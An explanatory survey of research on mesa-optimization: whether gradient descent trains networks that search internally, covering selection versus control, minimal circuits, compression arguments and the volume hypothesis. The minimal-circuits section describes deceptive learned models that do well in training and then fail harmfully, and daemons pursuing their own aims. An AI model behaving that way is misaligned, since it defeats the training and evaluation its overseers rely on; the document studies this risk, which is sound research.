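Training might never find a searching network, even if that network would have the best possible score. Gradient descent is local, so it needs a path from the starting network to the searching one along which performance mostly improves. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of finding a given algorithm its reachability. They worried that optimization algorithms are so complicated that a large part of one might have to be in place before it improved performance at all. For example, a network that can generate plans but cannot yet tell good ones from bad gains little from generating them. The toy model leaves out this difficulty because it lets training choose the best x directly.

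Later work on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, shows that what a network learns can depend heavily on its training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained a two-layer transformer to decide which pairs of points have a path between them. It got almost every random graph of 20 points entirely right, but its score fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points. The paper's theory attributes such failures to a shortcut in which the model predicts that two points are connected if both have many links.

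This kind of network should have been able to do better. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can trace paths of up to 3^L links. A chain of ten points has nine links, which is the limit for two layers. They also prove that training on graphs within this limit strengthens the exact algorithm, while a large share of graphs beyond it strengthens the shortcut. When they restricted training to graphs within the limit, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm. This algorithm extends every path at once and never ranks options, so it isn't an inner search in the 2019 sense. But gradient descent did miss an exact solution that the network could represent, then found it once the training data changed.

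Depth-first search is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, since it tries alternatives and backs out of those that fail. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search through gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The trained network also handles graphs it has not seen. It was trained on carefully chosen records of depth-first search, so it had a correct move to imitate at each step. The proof does not cover training with a reward for reaching the target, which would give much less guidance.

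*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found that transformers could learn to search graphs when given the right training distribution, but struggled on larger graphs regardless of model size. They still struggled when they could write out intermediate steps. The paper left open whether much larger models, or a curriculum that starts with easy graphs, would do better.

### Other features of the training set-up

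Increasing **model capacity**, the range of algorithms that a network can represent, can make search more or less likely. A table with a separate entry for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, however large it is. A more flexible network can represent more algorithms, so one of them is more likely to be a search. But a limit on size favours compressed policies, including search, because training has to get as much performance as it can from the available space.

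The number of layers matters separately from the total size. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for graphs with many links, a single layer needs a representation whose size grows with the square of the number of points just to choose the next step of a depth-first search. With two layers, the size needed for the whole search grows only slightly faster than the number of points. For three or more layers, they construct networks that look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, where k is the number of layers, so five layers give 5 steps and ten give 129. These results show what weights can express, but training might not find those weights.

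**Simplicity bias** favours search through the compression argument. Engineers add some of this bias deliberately, by penalizing large parameters or making parts of a network share weights. Some also comes from the architecture, since networks tend to fit data with simple functions even without a penalty. On AXRP, Hubinger argued from simplicity bias that longer training makes mesa-optimizers more likely. A network that keeps training after it has fitted the data may move from the first solution it found toward a simpler one. The toy model supports the opposite conclusion. With f(x) = x², the best amount of search stays at N/2 as P grows, once the budget can cover it, and all the extra training goes into heuristics. The results differ because the toy model doesn't include simplicity bias.

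**Penalties on run time** make search less likely, because a network that must be fast does better with heuristics worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues even conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task can never be a mesa-optimizer. Limiting the number of layers has a similar effect, because a wide, shallow network can do much of its work in parallel but has few successive steps in which to generate and refine options.

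**Memory between steps** relaxes that limit. A recurrent network can keep a partial result in its hidden state, so it does not have to finish a search in one pass. A transformer that writes out its reasoning can do something similar. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the text written so far records which points the search has visited. Hubinger and colleagues thought that memory lasting from one episode to the next would relax the limit further, but in 2019 they considered such an architecture purely hypothetical.

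A hard-coded search, like AlphaZero's, reduces the benefit of the network learning its own. Hubinger later added that the network might still learn one if the built-in search was the wrong kind for the problem.

### People in the training data

Hubinger and colleagues also expected tasks that involve people to favour mesa-optimizers. People often choose by comparing options, so a network that predicts them may need to reason about optimization, and it could then use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. One forum reader tested this argument by replacing "optimization" with other words. Being able to reason about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesize, and a system may reason about arithmetic without using the kind of machinery that does sums. Optimization might be general enough to be an exception, but the paper does not show that it is.

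Another comment distinguished two ideas in this part of the argument. A network might model people as part of its environment, or it might learn to reason as they do because that is a good way to reproduce what they write or decide. The second idea is at least plausible for predicting the outcome of a criminal trial and for writing fiction, though a participant in the discussion who found it plausible called the argument speculative.

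The argument has become more relevant since 2019, because language models learn first by predicting text that people wrote. The 2019 paper is mostly about reinforcement learning. Hanada now presents mesa-optimization as something that can happen whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word. Hubinger has become more doubtful that pure prediction would produce an agent with goals of its own, and expects a predictor instead in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). The two views are compatible, because a predictor could search among hypotheses about the next word without planning to bring anything about.

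### The analogy with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues use biological evolution as an existence proof that one search process can produce another. Natural selection favours organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Most organisms follow responses that natural selection has tuned. The paper gives plants as an example and uses the toy model's reasoning to explain why they behave simply, since evolution has to spread its tuning over every condition a plant might meet. An animal with a nervous system can choose what to do based on what it perceives at the time. Humans can even do things that have no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. They don't usually aim to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children, so a search process can produce another that has a different criterion.

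The paper contrasts gradient descent with evolution, which selects DNA that then directs the growth of a brain. A human genome has about three billion base pairs and an adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify each connection separately. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. It creates pressure to describe the brain compactly, which, by the compression argument, may have favoured brains that search. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so ordinary deep learning has no such funnel. One might appear if a system learned to design other networks' architectures, because it would need a single policy for designing networks that can solve many different problems.

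The existence of human planners is therefore weak evidence of how often gradient descent will produce a searching network. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. In 2021 Hubinger described humans as mesa-optimizers of a form, but not a central example, and warned that thinking too much about them could easily lead people astray. Filan pointed out that people often act on instinct or earlier decisions. Hubinger answered that constant search would take too much computation, and that people might occasionally use careful planning to revise the heuristics they live by.

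### A hypothesis without an experiment

Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and offered no experiment. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so an attempt to produce it at the time would have required an artificial set-up. The result would also have been hard to check, because researchers could see little of what went on inside neural networks and had no general and precise definition of an optimizer. The paper's definition requires an explicitly represented objective but does not say how to recognize one among millions of weights. Hubinger and colleagues also assumed that a network that searches will pursue a coherent objective. They thought this reasonable, though they were unsure whether search was necessary or sufficient for it.

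"Risks from Learned Optimization" stated confidently that the systems of its day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Two years later, Filan asked Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper, how often trained networks were mesa-optimizers of any kind. Hubinger had "no idea" and guessed that most were not. He gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It behaved as though it wanted to win, but he thought it was probably a collection of heuristics with little search.

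By late 2025, Hubinger's remaining concern was mostly about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. Success at these tasks might require an agent that pursues goals consistently over time. Hubinger thought developers had done too little training of this kind to test the 2019 argument.

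## What counts as inner search, and whether training selects for it (2019 to 2024)

The 2019 argument concerns networks that compare options, but a network could also steer reliably toward a goal without comparing anything. Some critics thought training would mostly produce networks like that. Others thought these critics had too crude a picture of search. The debate took place mainly on AI safety forums and relied on thought experiments because participants had very little data from inside real networks.

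### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process generates options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best it has found. A bad option wastes only the time spent evaluating it. A control process gets a single run, in which each action has real effects and changes what the system can do next. The system cannot observe how a different course would have turned out. Demski counts bandit tasks, like those of 2016, as control problems because every pull of an arm affects the total reward.

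A thermostat is a simple controller that measures the temperature and turns the heating on or off to correct any difference from the set temperature. A guided missile may also track its target in a simple model of the world, but Demski guessed that it computes its course from a formula.

Suppose two missiles each have to hit a target that moves in a straight line at a known speed. The first calculates the right heading directly from geometry. The second simulates 360 headings, one degree apart, and takes the one that passes closest to the target. They would fly the same course to within a degree, and both have a model of the world and a goal within it. But only the second fits the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019, because it searches through options and ranks them. Their definition covers this kind of selection but excludes control that works without such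 a search, as in the first missile.

A chess program with a tree search does both selection and control. It is a controller in the game itself, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among thousands of simulated continuations. Demski called this the best way we know to build a very powerful controller. However, the quality of the program's model limits the quality of its search.

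Demski was not sure it was right to leave control out, since a powerful controller could pursue the wrong goal without any search. One of the 2019 paper's authors welcomed the distinction and said the paper focused on selection because a selector in a very unfamiliar situation will still pick whatever scores well on its mesa-objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The author had little confidence in this argument. The group would have preferred a definition based on behaviour, since behaviour causes the harm, but had not found one. The author also doubted that formulas would be enough for harder tasks, and thought that a missile that had to identify a good target by itself and evade countermeasures would probably need some search.

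Demski later used "mesa-searcher" for a trained network that runs an internal search and "mesa-controller" for any trained network that steers effectively toward an objective, with or without search. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) describes a continuum from brute-force search to a lookup table. Searches guided by heuristics fall in between, as do methods such as binary search that exploit a problem's structure, and calculus, which can find an optimum directly without iteration. Demski saw no need to set a cutoff for what counts as search, because two networks that are equally effective at pursuing the wrong objective are equally worrying.

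A term this broad may not pick out anything in particular. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that any highly competent policy would count as a mesa-controller. Demski accepted this and proposed excluding systems whose goals concern only their immediate output, but was unsure how to define them. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, came to consider the name "mesa-optimisation" a mistake and would have preferred something like "learned goal-directedness". That name suits the safety concern better, but it makes the 2019 compression argument harder to apply. That argument is about how briefly a search can be described, so it gives no direct reason to expect a controller that never searches.

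### The smallest circuit for a task

If search takes extra computation, rewarding a network for using less computation might prevent it. Paul Christiano considered the extreme case in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). A boolean circuit is a set of simple logic gates wired together without loops, and Christiano asked whether the smallest one that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an optimizer with aims of its own that solves the problem only because doing so serves those aims.

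Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task could not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and during training the answer is always yes. A circuit with "yes" wired in could skip that reasoning, so it would be smaller. It is hard to prove that such a shortcut always exists, because the reasoning might be so entangled with the useful computation that no efficient procedure could separate them.

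A commenter proposed a counterexample in which a circuit predicts an opponent's moves over a series of games. The circuit may have to contain a copy of the opponent, which is an agent with its own aims. The opponent could also play the training games in a way that leads the predictor's owner into a strategy that fails in later games. The daemon in this example comes from the task, because the task is to predict an adversary.

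*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a more general argument against Christiano's suspicion. It considers a collection of tasks such as "classify this image according to these training examples". The smallest circuit that handles all of them may be one that runs a learning algorithm on the examples and then uses the model it finds. Suppose that on one of these tasks the learned model is deceptive, meaning that it does well in training and then fails in a harmful way. Hubinger combines the collection into one large task, whose starting state determines which of the original tasks the circuit must solve. The smallest circuit for the large task is then the same learning circuit, so it too produces the deceptive model. A small learning algorithm need not look for small models, so selecting for a small circuit doesn't necessarily select for a small model inside it.

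One commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches, and would work for any property in place of deceptiveness. The proof shows that asking whether a minimal circuit can be deceptive for a single task is equivalent to asking whether one can be deceptive for a set of tasks. The case for a deceptive minimal circuit therefore depends on whether the smallest circuit that solves some set of tasks is one that learns, and on whether that learning can go wrong.

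Another commenter doubted the first of these, because a circuit could identify which task it faced and run a policy prepared for it, without learning. Hubinger answered that stored policies take more space with every new task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. A rough calculation in a later forum exchange supports this for some searches. One can turn a program that runs for t steps into a circuit of about t² gates, so a search of 1,000 steps needs about a million gates. A table with an answer for every 20-bit input is about the same size, with a million entries, but a table for 30-bit inputs has about a billion. If the search time also grows exponentially with the length of the input, the search can lose its advantage over the table. A set of good heuristics might still be smaller than either the search circuit or the table.

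None of this describes gradient descent very closely. Christiano thought the question had little importance in itself, because almost all realistic training methods have a strong bias toward simplicity, for example when parts of a network share weights. Gradient descent also does not minimize circuit size. The layout of a standard network fixes the number of operations it performs, useful or not, so removing a daemon's unnecessary reasoning would not reduce the amount of computation. Removing it would help only if the freed capacity could improve performance and gradient descent could reach that improvement in small steps.

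### Search under a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov bases an objection on that fixed budget in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Vendrov uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, and a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. Programmers often write such processes because they want short programs and have computing time to spare. For example, the shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it repeatedly until it is in order, but that program would be too slow for almost any use.

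Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 successive steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to get the best approximate answer within those limits. Search would use computation and memory that the network could otherwise use for other things.

The network has 5 billion operations in total. If scoring one option takes 50 million, it can score 100 options, and choosing the best of 100 gives at most 6.6 bits of optimization. Each score would use only a hundredth of the computation the network could otherwise use to find a good action directly. The direct method may well work better when the task has patterns that a larger calculation can exploit, but when there are none, as in the 2019 game with a scrambled string, only scoring more options helps. Vendrov made an exception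 for cases like this, and thought that reinforcement learning agents in randomized mazes might learn to search.

A reader asked why search had to be all or nothing, since a network could use heuristics to decide which few options to examine. Vendrov agreed that there was a continuum and that networks might already do something like this. But Vendrov would not call a network very search-like if nearly all its work went into producing a good first guess, which it then refined only a few times. Vendrov offered AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, as an example of strong play without search, but was guessing about its internals. Vendrov was less sure about AlphaZero's network when it plays without tree search, because the network learned by imitating the results of tree search.

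The objection gives a reason to think mesa-searchers are less likely, but it does not apply to mesa-controllers, which represent an outcome and steer toward it like a thermostat. Vendrov accepted that gradient descent might produce such a network.

### Constraints and subproblems

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) replied that efficient search looks very little like listing options and scoring them. He defined a general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan.

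Wentworth's example is a trip to buy groceries. With 12 shops and 40 possible times in the week, there are 480 combinations before considering routes. Free time is scarce, so a person looks at the calendar first and finds, say, three openings. Frozen food has to go straight home, which leaves only the opening at the end of a day. Shops are plentiful, so the nearest one will do. Each constraint rules out many plans at once, so the person never has to imagine most of them in full.

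The method also works for computers. A* is a standard algorithm for finding routes, and it extends the partial route with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the distance travelled to reach point n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. In a maze, h(n) can be the straight-line distance to the exit, which would be the true distance if there were no walls. Wentworth calls this relaxation, which means dropping some constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution to guide the search on the original one. Relaxation can generate heuristics for many problems. Heuristics also tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with most road trips, wherever they end. A network could therefore learn one set of heuristics and use it for many goals.

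Wentworth thought this strengthened the compression argument. If an algorithm needs few parameters, the rest can vary, so more parameter settings produce that algorithm and training is more likely to find one of them. Search also breaks down into smaller searches. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A single module that accepts any start and destination can handle both searches, which takes less space than a separate procedure for each. Wentworth calls such a module retargetable, because changing the goal it receives changes the plan it returns.

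Readers complained that the definition was too broad and seemed to include lookup tables. Wentworth answered that the definition excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Vendrov noted that it would still include Gauss-Jordan elimination, a procedure that solves systems of linear equations without trying any wrong answers. Vendrov also thought that people might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities when solving problems, which would not be much searching.

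Much of the disagreement between Wentworth and Vendrov is about what the word "search" means. Both accept that a network might solve problems by breaking them into parts, and Wentworth's examples are a good reply to the claim that search must be wasteful. But they also disagree about training. Wentworth expects it to favour a few general pieces over many specialized ones, while Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly enough to make up for the computation that search uses. The answer depends on which networks gradient descent tends to find, and neither had experiments that measured this for search.

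### Networks with a fixed number of steps

Wentworth's argument from compactness assumes that a network can reuse its modules, as a program can call the same routine a hundred times without getting longer. *Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that a transformer cannot use the same module repeatedly in sequence within one forward pass, the single run through its layers that produces an output. Information moves only upward through the layers, and each layer normally has its own weights. If a search needs to score options six times in succession, and the scoring routine takes a million parameters, the transformer needs six million, while a recurrent network could use the same million each time. The transformer can still reuse weights in parallel, since each layer applies the same weights at every position in its input.

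The number of layers also limits how many successive steps a forward pass can contain. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), a sequel to the Conjecture post, concludes that a forward pass can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. Selection and control would then both consist of heuristics, and the boundary between them would be hard to find inside a network, since a thermostat could count as a search over two options, "up" and "down".

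This argument seems right about the boundary but less convincing as a reason to doubt that networks search. Every practical search has a limit. A chess program that stops after four moves and estimates the value of the resulting positions also uses heuristics to approximate a longer search, and nobody denies that it searches. A fixed depth restricts how much search fits into one pass, but less than it appears to, because some algorithms combine many steps in parallel, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction.

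Language models also run many forward passes in a row. In a discussion of *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026), one participant noted that later layers at every following position can use a decision made in an early layer at one position. The model can therefore pass on much more than the words it writes. Each such step moves information to a later layer, and there are around 100 layers, so a computation cannot continue this way indefinitely. It can continue indefinitely through the written text, because the model processes that text again from the first layer.

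Recurrent networks avoid the fixed limit. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an experiment from February 2023 by a researcher who wanted examples of mesa-optimizers. The network applied the same layers repeatedly to a picture of a maze. The researcher trained it on labelled solutions to 9-by-9 mazes, scoring it after a random number of repetitions so that it could stop at any point. The researcher then ran it on a 33-by-33 maze and found that it solved mazes by filling in dead ends. A square with only one open neighbour can't be on the route unless it is the start or the exit. Blocking such squares repeatedly leaves only the route in a maze without loops.

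This is hardly a search by Vendrov's definition, because the network never forms two routes and compares them. But it does rule out parts of the maze step by step, much as Wentworth's shopper rules out times. The 2024 sequel lists ten operations that can make up a search, including eliminating, generating, evaluating, comparing, modifying and selecting options. It also proposes a definition that covers all ten, but calls it useless because it is too broad to help researchers decide what to look for in a network. It suggests looking for the individual operations instead.

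### Four features to look for

Counting the bits by which a network narrows its options doesn't show that it is searching either, because an image classifier also narrows many possible labels to one. However, the disputes suggest four features that researchers can test for separately.

| Feature | Evidence for it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates represented | The network encodes at least two options for the same decision, including some it rejects | A probe finds only the action the network goes on to take |
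| Consequences predicted | The network encodes what would follow from different options | A probe finds a later state that is obvious from the current input |
| Scores compared | Changing the value of one option, or the goal, changes which option ranks highest | The network encodes only how well it is doing overall |
| Choice changed | Altering a candidate, prediction or score changes the action in the way a search would | An alteration only makes the network perform worse |

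A tree search has all four features and a thermostat has essentially none. The missile that uses a formula predicts where its target will be, and changing that prediction would change its course. So an experiment that found only a prediction and its effect on behaviour would not distinguish search from control. Evidence that a network rejects candidates or compares scores would help. The maze network rejects squares but does not appear to score routes. A bandit network that computed a value for each arm and chose the highest would have candidates and scores, but would not need to predict beyond the next payout.

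The fourth feature is necessary because a probe can mislead. *Searching for Search* gives the example of probes that could read "king safety" from AlphaZero's network but might have been detecting something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. Interventions have problems too, because it is hard to make a network treat the king as safe without disturbing much else it encodes.

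Failing to find candidates is weaker evidence than finding them. Expert chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, and a network may likewise compress its options into a form that a simple probe cannot read. It may also search over threats it has to answer, and a researcher who looks only for sequences of moves would miss that search.

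## Which networks gradient descent prefers (2020 to 2026)

Many different parameter settings fit the same training data, so whether training produces an inner search depends partly on which one it finds. Wentworth and Vendrov had no measurements of this. Machine learning researchers, however, have studied it to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples usually do well on new examples, even though most functions that fit the training data would do badly.

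### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, start from the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. For example, a very small network might take an input x that is 0 or 1, have parameters w and b, and output 1 if wx + b > 0 and 0 otherwise. Suppose we pick w and b at random, each uniformly between −1 and 1. The output for x = 0 depends on whether b is positive, and the output for x = 1 depends on whether w + b is positive, so there are four possible functions.

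| Function | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | b ≤ 0 and w + b ≤ 0 | 3/8 |
| Always 1 | b > 0 and w + b > 0 | 3/8 |
| Same as x | b ≤ 0 and w + b > 0 | 1/8 |
| Opposite of x | b > 0 and w + b ≤ 0 | 1/8 |

The possible pairs (w, b) fill a square of area 4, and the probability of each function is its share of that area. Each of the two rarer functions occupies a triangle of area 1/2, so the map is biased towards the two constant functions before any training. Training data then rule some functions out. If the only training example is x = 0 with the output 0, "always 0" and "same as x" both fit, and a random setting that fits is three times as likely to compute the constant.

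Valle Pérez and colleagues did the same with a network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and has two hidden layers of 40 units. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can express nearly all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random parameter settings and counted how often each function came up. The counts fit a simple curve, on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

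The common functions were also simple, in the sense that a compression algorithm can greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. A result from algorithmic information theory predicts this pattern:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + c)

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and a and c are constants that depend on the map. If a is 1, every extra bit in the shortest program for f halves the upper bound on f's probability. Hubinger cited this kind of result on AXRP to support the compression argument. The bound limits the probability of complicated functions, but it does not guarantee that any particular simple function is likely.

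### The volume hypothesis

Training does not pick parameters at random, but Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses minibatches, samples almost uniformly from the parameter settings that give no training errors. Later researchers use the name "volume hypothesis" for this kind of claim, that the probability of gradient descent finding a solution is roughly proportional to the volume of parameter space the solution occupies. They usually measure this volume as the probability that randomly initialized parameters produce the solution. If the hypothesis is right, the architecture determines which functions are common, and gradient descent only has to fit the data.

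The small network shows how random sampling can get the proportions wrong. With x = 0 as the only training input, gradient descent can change b but not w, because the slope for w is multiplied by x. Half of all starting points already fit the example, and three quarters of those compute "always 0". From the other half, small steps lower b until it is just below zero, where the sign of w determines the function. If training stops there, 5/8 of all runs compute "always 0", compared with 6/8 under random sampling. If training continues to lower b, as it would with many common losses, every run eventually computes "always 0". Random sampling correctly predicts which function is more common, but how often training produces that function depends on when it stops.

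Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison with larger networks. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. The researchers trained it from a million random starts, stopping each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. They then recorded the network's labels for 100 test images and treated each distinct list as a separate function. They used the share of runs that ended in function f to estimate P_SGD(f|S), the probability that SGD finds f when it trains on the set S.

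They compared this with the probability of f among random parameter settings that fit the training set:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S)

P(f) is the probability that a network with random parameters computes f, and P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S. For "always 0" in the small network, P(f)/P(S) is 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 3/4. Guessing parameters until they fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the random network exactly in the limit of infinite width. They drew a million functions from it too.

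There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, but 913 functions appeared in both samples. They accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process. For a common function, the probabilities under SGD and the Gaussian process were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with convolutional and recurrent networks, and with Adam and other variants of SGD, though each variant shifted the probabilities slightly.

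A factor of ten is a small discrepancy when the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, but it would be a large one for predicting which of two common solutions training will produce. The experiment also relies on wide networks, for which the Gaussian process is a good approximation, and it treats two networks as the same if they agree on 100 images.

### The space around a trained network

A different test estimates the volume of the region around a trained network's parameters in which its outputs barely change. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures how far the parameters can move in each of many random directions before the network's output probabilities change by a small fixed amount. In n dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance moved. With a million parameters,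 a direction that extends 1% further therefore adds about 10⁴³⁰⁰ times as much to the average. A few long directions dominate the average, and purely random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often, using the running averages that Adam keeps during training to find them, but their estimates are still usually too low.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose put the chance of drawing a network this similar from the starting distribution at 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The volume hypothesis depends only on how one solution's volume compares with another's, so this figure does not count against it. To make such a comparison, they trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters twice, once normally and once with an added penalty for doing well on a separate set of images. The second, "poisoned" network fitted the training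 data but did worse on new images. It had the smaller volume, as the hypothesis predicts. Even so, they think training probably does not sample exactly in proportion to volume. They find a weaker version of the hypothesis more reasonable, in which the proportions hold between separate low-loss regions but not within each one.

Volume also depends on the training data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 600 of them, but training on only those 600 never finds it. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volumes of such networks and found that the better networks had much smaller volumes on the small dataset than the one training found. Adding data shrank almost all the volumes, but those of the poor networks shrank faster, so those of the better networks became relatively large.

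A network that searches might likewise fit a narrow training set but occupy too little volume for gradient descent to find it. More varied data could increase its share by excluding heuristics that work only in a few situations. This would support the 2019 argument about variety without assuming a fixed budget of optimization, as that argument does, but Fan and colleagues did not study networks that search. In two of their tasks, modular arithmetic and separating the arms of a spiral, training also found solutions with less volume than some alternatives. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions of similar networks may together have had more volume than a few larger ones.

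### Guessing until the data fit

Instead of using gradient descent, Guess and Check draws random parameter settings until one fits the training data, so it samples solutions in proportion to their volume in parameter space. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks found this way did about as well on new examples as those trained by gradient descent. In 2024 Peleg and Hein attributed that result to details of the experimental set-up, and found that Guess and Check did worse than gradient descent, especially with wide networks.

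Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that gradient descent can have an advantage. They study matrix factorization, in which a network learns a matrix (a table of numbers) as the product of several weight matrices. The training data are measurements of an unknown matrix, each a weighted sum of its entries. In their experiments, the unknown matrix was 5 by 5, so the 15 measurements left 10 of its 25 dimensions undetermined. But the matrix had rank one, meaning every row was a multiple of the same row. Nine numbers are enough to specify such a matrix, so a learner that prefers low rank can still recover it.

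Random guessing loses this preference as the network gets wider. The product of very wide random matrices behaves like a table of independent random numbers, and measuring some combinations of independent numbers gives no information about the rest. Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check on very wide networks does no better on the unmeasured part than a random setting that ignores the data. With Gaussian parameters, the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the width. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from a small random start does recover the matrix, at least for two-layer networks without a nonlinearity and with suitable measurements.

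Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so Guess and Check recovers a rank-one matrix more reliably as the number of layers grows. The volume hypothesis is therefore not a general law, since it holds for deep factorizations but fails for wide ones. Large language models are both wide and deep, and the theorems don't establish which effect would be stronger in them.

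In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) thought dataset size might explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues, whose results supported the hypothesis, had used many more. Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights can only be −1 or +1, so the volume of a solution is a count of networks. The smallest network had 75,958 weights, far too many for guessing to work.

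They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics instead. It starts with one network and repeatedly proposes flipping a few weights. It also keeps an estimate, g(A, Q), of how many networks have training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. It accepts a move to accuracies (A′, Q′) with probability

min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′))

After every step, the method increases its estimate for the current combination of accuracies, which makes it less likely to return there. Once it visits every combination about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. Pakman and colleagues could then find the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, which is the accuracy random guessing would almost always reach. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent on the whole training set, for the smallest network and two image datasets.

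| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap narrowed in most of the comparisons, but for a deeper network on MNIST it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Gradient descent was still ahead in every case.

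The trend is less clear when measured by errors. With 30 images from MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The results support a smaller role for gradient descent as the amount of data grows, but it is hard to extrapolate from 600 images and two-valued weights to the networks people use.

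### A limit set by the step size

Gradient descent also has a path to follow, and the size of its steps restricts where that path can settle. Take a loss of ½Sx², where S is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The slope at x is Sx, so one step with learning rate η gives

x ← (1 − ηS)x

With η = 0.1 and S = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5. Starting from 1, x goes to −0.5 and then 0.25, approaching the minimum. With S = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x goes to −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in magnitude. The limit is S = 2/η, which is 20 here. The loss (θ − 3)² has a curvature of 2, which is exactly the limit for a learning rate of 1, so θ jumped from 0 to 6 and back.

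A real network has a different curvature in each direction, and its sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe how training can still work after sharpness reaches the limit of 2/η. They trained an image transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit is 200. Its sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The parameters then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, the bounces grew, and the loss rose. But sharpness soon fell below 200 again and the bouncing died down. Sharpness stayed near the limit for the rest of training, while the loss fluctuated in the short run but fell in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

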